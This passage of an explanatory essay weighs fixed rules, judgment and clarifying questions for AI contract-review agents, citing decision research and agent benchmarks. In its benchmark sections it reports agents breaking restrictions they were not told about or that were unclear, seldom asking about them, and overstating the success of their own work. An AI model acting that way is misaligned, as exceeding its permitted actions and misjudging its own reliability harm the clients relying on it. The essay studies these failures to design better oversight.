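Equal weights predicted the students' grades better than regression did, with 90 students and ten measures, but predicted the psychiatric diagnoses less well, with 861 patients and 11 test scores. Dawes puts the threshold for using regression at 15 or 20 cases per fact. A company with 60 past decisions about liability caps and eight facts about each deal has only 7.5. It would probably do better to list the facts that favour a higher cap and count how many apply than to have software estimate how much each one matters.

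Adding preferences up like this works for those that can be traded against one another, such as price and speed, but it doesn't work for non-negotiable terms, as the weighted rubrics used in training showed.

### The broken leg

A formula uses only the facts somebody put into it. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began this line of research, gave the standard example of when to override one. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the formula, because the broken leg is easy to verify and nearly settles the matter. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data.

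The contract equivalent might be a supplier that filed for bankruptcy this morning. Its draft caps liability at 24 months' fees, which satisfies the playbook, but the supplier couldn't pay.

People see exceptions to a rule more often than they occur. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no judge who had outperformed it. Suppose the company's rule gives the wrong answer on six of 100 clauses. An agent overrides it ten times, correcting four wrong answers but making six right ones wrong. The company now has eight wrong answers instead of six, even though the agent caught most of the real exceptions.

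Overriding the rule can still be worthwhile if missing a real exception is much worse than inventing a false one. But the agent could also bring all ten cases to a lawyer. If the lawyer decides them correctly, only two wrong answers remain.

### How far this applies to language models

Language models seem to share some of the same weakness at combining evidence. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested how well six models judged the urgency of patients' need for care as a consultation unfolded. The models' performance levelled off at the first checkpoint, and later evidence sometimes made it worse. Their answers also agreed with one another more than with the correct answers.

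*REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 language models on seven kinds of clinical prediction, and they mostly did 10–20% worse than ordinary statistical methods. Only one model beat those methods, on one measure of one task, scoring 0.854 against 0.847. The comparison was uneven, because the statistical methods were trained on data from earlier patients while the language models had only a prompt. The language models tested are also now old. Still, the result resembles what Grove and colleagues found for human experts.

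These findings may not apply to contracts. Most of the older studies used facts that were already numbers to predict a later outcome, such as a student's grades. An agent reviewing a contract first has to get the facts out of somebody else's prose, which no formula in these studies could do. Faithful delegation is also judged by what the client would approve of, so a formula that predicted losses better than the company's lawyers might still make choices the company didn't want.

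Written rules may also improve consistency less for a language model than for a human judge. A formula helps a human judge partly by removing the effects of bad days. A language model doesn't have bad days in that sense, and in the PolicyGuard experiment the model mostly repeated the same errors from run to run even with direct prompting.

The division of labour carries over best. The language model can find the cap, the annual fees and the exceptions, just as the doctors recorded the features of each biopsy. A fixed procedure can then combine what it finds, as in PolicyGuard.

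### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking if it is likely to save more than it costs. Let p be the chance that the agent has misread what the client wants, L the loss if it has, and c the cost of asking, including any delay. The agent should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose a misreading would cost the company $20,000 and a question costs $200 of a lawyer's time. The agent should ask if the chance of a misreading is above 1%, because the expected loss is then more than $200. At 5%, the expected loss is $1,000, so the agent should ask. At 0.5%, it is $100, so the agent should go ahead.

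This version assumes that the lawyer's answer is always right. If the lawyer would misread the case 1% of the time, asking saves $800 instead of $1,000. An answer that the agent can reuse is worth more. If the 0.5% case will come up in ten more contracts, storing the answer as a rule avoids an expected loss of $100 in each of the 11, or $1,100 in total, so the question becomes worth asking.

The loss also depends on whether the agent's action can be undone. A mistaken redline usually adds a round of negotiation, because the company can withdraw it, while a mistaken acceptance may bind the company for years. So the best time for the agent to ask is often just before a step it can't undo.

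The calculation doesn't extend the agent's authority. Where the playbook requires escalation, the agent has to ask however confident it is.

Having the agent ask whenever it has a doubt would also be too expensive. Fifty contracts checked against a playbook of 95 rules make 4,750 decisions a year, and questions about a tenth of them would cost $95,000. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* suggests reducing the number of questions by having the agent look up what it can and ask the user only about gaps that depend on the user's preferences or intent. For example, the agent can find last year's fees in a file, but it would need to ask whether the company would delay a purchase for a better cap.

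### Whether agents ask

Agents ask questions in ordinary use. The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent stops to ask on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. That doesn't show that it asks about the right things. Researchers have tested this by deliberately removing information from tasks.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version is complete, and the others leave the goal, the background information or the restrictions on the agent's actions either ambiguous or missing. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work, for a total of 20,160 runs. An independent check recorded whether the agent finished the task and whether it obeyed every restriction in the complete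 version, including any it hadn't been told about.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| A goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear restrictions | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any mention of the restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish without a goal, and a client would notice that failure. Leaving out the restrictions didn't change how often agents finished, but they broke at least one restriction every time they did.

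We shouldn't expect the 4.7% rate in real work, because an agent can hardly obey a restriction nobody mentioned, and the researchers had supplied tools that made breaking one easy. The result in the row above is more worrying because those agents had been told that restrictions existed, or given part of them, and could have asked what the restrictions covered.

Agents seldom asked questions when a task was incomplete. They asked in 9–11% of these tasks with three of the harnesses (the software around the model) and in 27% with the fourth. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model, so a company that wants an agent to ask more should look at the harness too.

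Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's results on the complete task. Success rose by 24 points when the goal was missing, but by only three when the restrictions were missing. Evidently, agents asked about missing goals but rarely about missing restrictions.

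In contract review, the goal is usually clear, and most of a playbook consists of limits. The agent is unlikely to ask about missing limits, so it makes sense to spend the effort on writing them down.

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in the information for each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact if the agent asked specifically about it.

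Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, and 39.3% when it had to ask. It asked about 61% of the gaps in its information, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3% and asked about only 14% of the gaps. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps or solved more than a tenth of the tasks.

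The drop in solved tasks exaggerates how badly the agents did at finding gaps, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. If an agent had a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, it would find all four in a typical task only 14% of the time. But missing about two gaps in five is still poor when the agent had a colleague ready to answer.

Most of the gaps became visible only after the work began. When Opus could read the task description but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An interview before the review, like the one Harvey's agent conducts, can't replace questions during it, because the agent won't know to ask about a definition on page 20 until it has read that page.

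Training can improve both the questions an agent asks and its decisions about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask when the answer is likely to be valuable. On a test that mixed vague and complete instructions, its agent asked questions in response to 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time. *LHAW* (2026) varies c in the formula above by changing how costly the agent believes a question to be, and measures how much each question improves the result.

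An agent may still need to ask questions however much it learns. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that an agent has to keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. The proof concerns the general case, in which earlier answers may reveal nothing about the next problem. Contracts are more repetitive, so the company can reasonably expect the agent to ask fewer questions each year but still ask some.

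### Whether agents know when they are unsure

To use the formula, an agent needs a good estimate of p. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate how likely a coding agent built on the same model was to succeed at each of 100 difficult tasks. After reading the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%.

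The company could correct for overconfidence, but the estimates would still barely separate good work from bad. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical adjustment almost eliminated GPT's average error. Given one success and one failure, though, GPT rated the success higher 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, where guessing would score 50%. After the adjustment, nearly every task would get an estimate close to 35%, so an agent using these estimates would ask about everything or about nothing.

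Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced the overconfidence. It more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52, though that is still trivial compared with a $200 question. It also seemed to help Claude and Gemini tell successes from failures, but with 100 tasks this could be chance.

Getting a second opinion from another model helped little when the models judged the task before any work began. All three models agreed on the likely outcome in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. When they looked for bugs in finished work, they agreed less often, but their agreement was a better sign that they were right.

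The tasks were hard programming problems, and the models dated from around the start of 2026. An agent handling a familiar clause will be right far more often, and newer models may judge themselves better. But the formula is still hard for them to apply. If a mistake would cost $20,000 and asking costs $200, the agent has to tell a 0.5% chance of error from a 5% one.

Some of the problem may come from how developers train models. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that after their initial training on text, models often estimate their uncertainty well, but later training can weaken this ability. If so, developers could fix that part of the problem by preserving the ability.

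Others train the ability directly. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent playing text-based games earned a reward when its stated confidence matched the outcome. It learned to tell which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task. A contract agent with the same skill could recognise that it is weak on annexes without knowing which annex it has just misread. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) applies a simple statistical model to the record of the agent's steps instead of relying on what the agent reports. As Dawes's work would suggest, this predicted success better than strong rival methods on eight benchmarks.

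For now, the company should probably estimate p itself, separately for each type of clause. If lawyers check 40 of the agent's decisions about AI-use clauses and find two wrong, the best estimate is 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%, but nearly all of that range is above the 1% threshold, so the agent should ask. A list of clauses that always go to a lawyer is a rule, and it applies even when the agent feels certain.

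### Five contract terms

Together, these conditions often call for a mix of rules, judgment and questions. Data-breach liability needs a fixed rule, much as Uber keeps its non-negotiable terms separate from its learned decisions. But the agent still needs judgment to find the sentence in the annex, and should ask if it can't tell what the sentence does. Governing law, meaning which state's or country's law applies to the contract, is simpler because the company can list the laws it accepts.

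The agent should start by asking the lawyers about any clause that lets a supplier train AI models on the company's data. Once they have answered a few times, their answer should become a rule.

An agent will probably always have to ask before making a concession to a major customer. Suppose the company also sells software, and a customer that provides 30% of its revenue demands a much higher cap on the company's liability. Refusing could lose the customer, accepting could expose the company to a ruinous claim, and the last such deal may be a poor guide to this one. The agent can work out the exposure and find the earlier concessions, but a director should decide.

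| Contract term | How often it comes up | Can the company state its wish and check the result? | How stable is the wish? | Cost of a serious mistake | Will someone need an explanation? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-breach liability | Every contract | Yes, though finding the relevant text takes judgment | Stable for years | Could exceed $0.5 million | Yes | Fixed rule; ask if the text is unclear |
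| Governing law | Every contract | Yes | Stable for years | Usually moderate | Occasionally | Rule with a list of accepted laws |
| Tone of comments | Every contract | Hard to state, easy to recognise | Varies between lawyers | Small | No | Judgment, guided by past comments |
| New AI-use clause | A few times a year, and rising | Not yet | Still forming | Large and perhaps irreversible | Yes | Ask, then write a rule |
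| Concession to a major customer | Once or twice a year | Only for the deal at hand | Changes with each deal | Large whichever way it goes | Yes | Ask every time |
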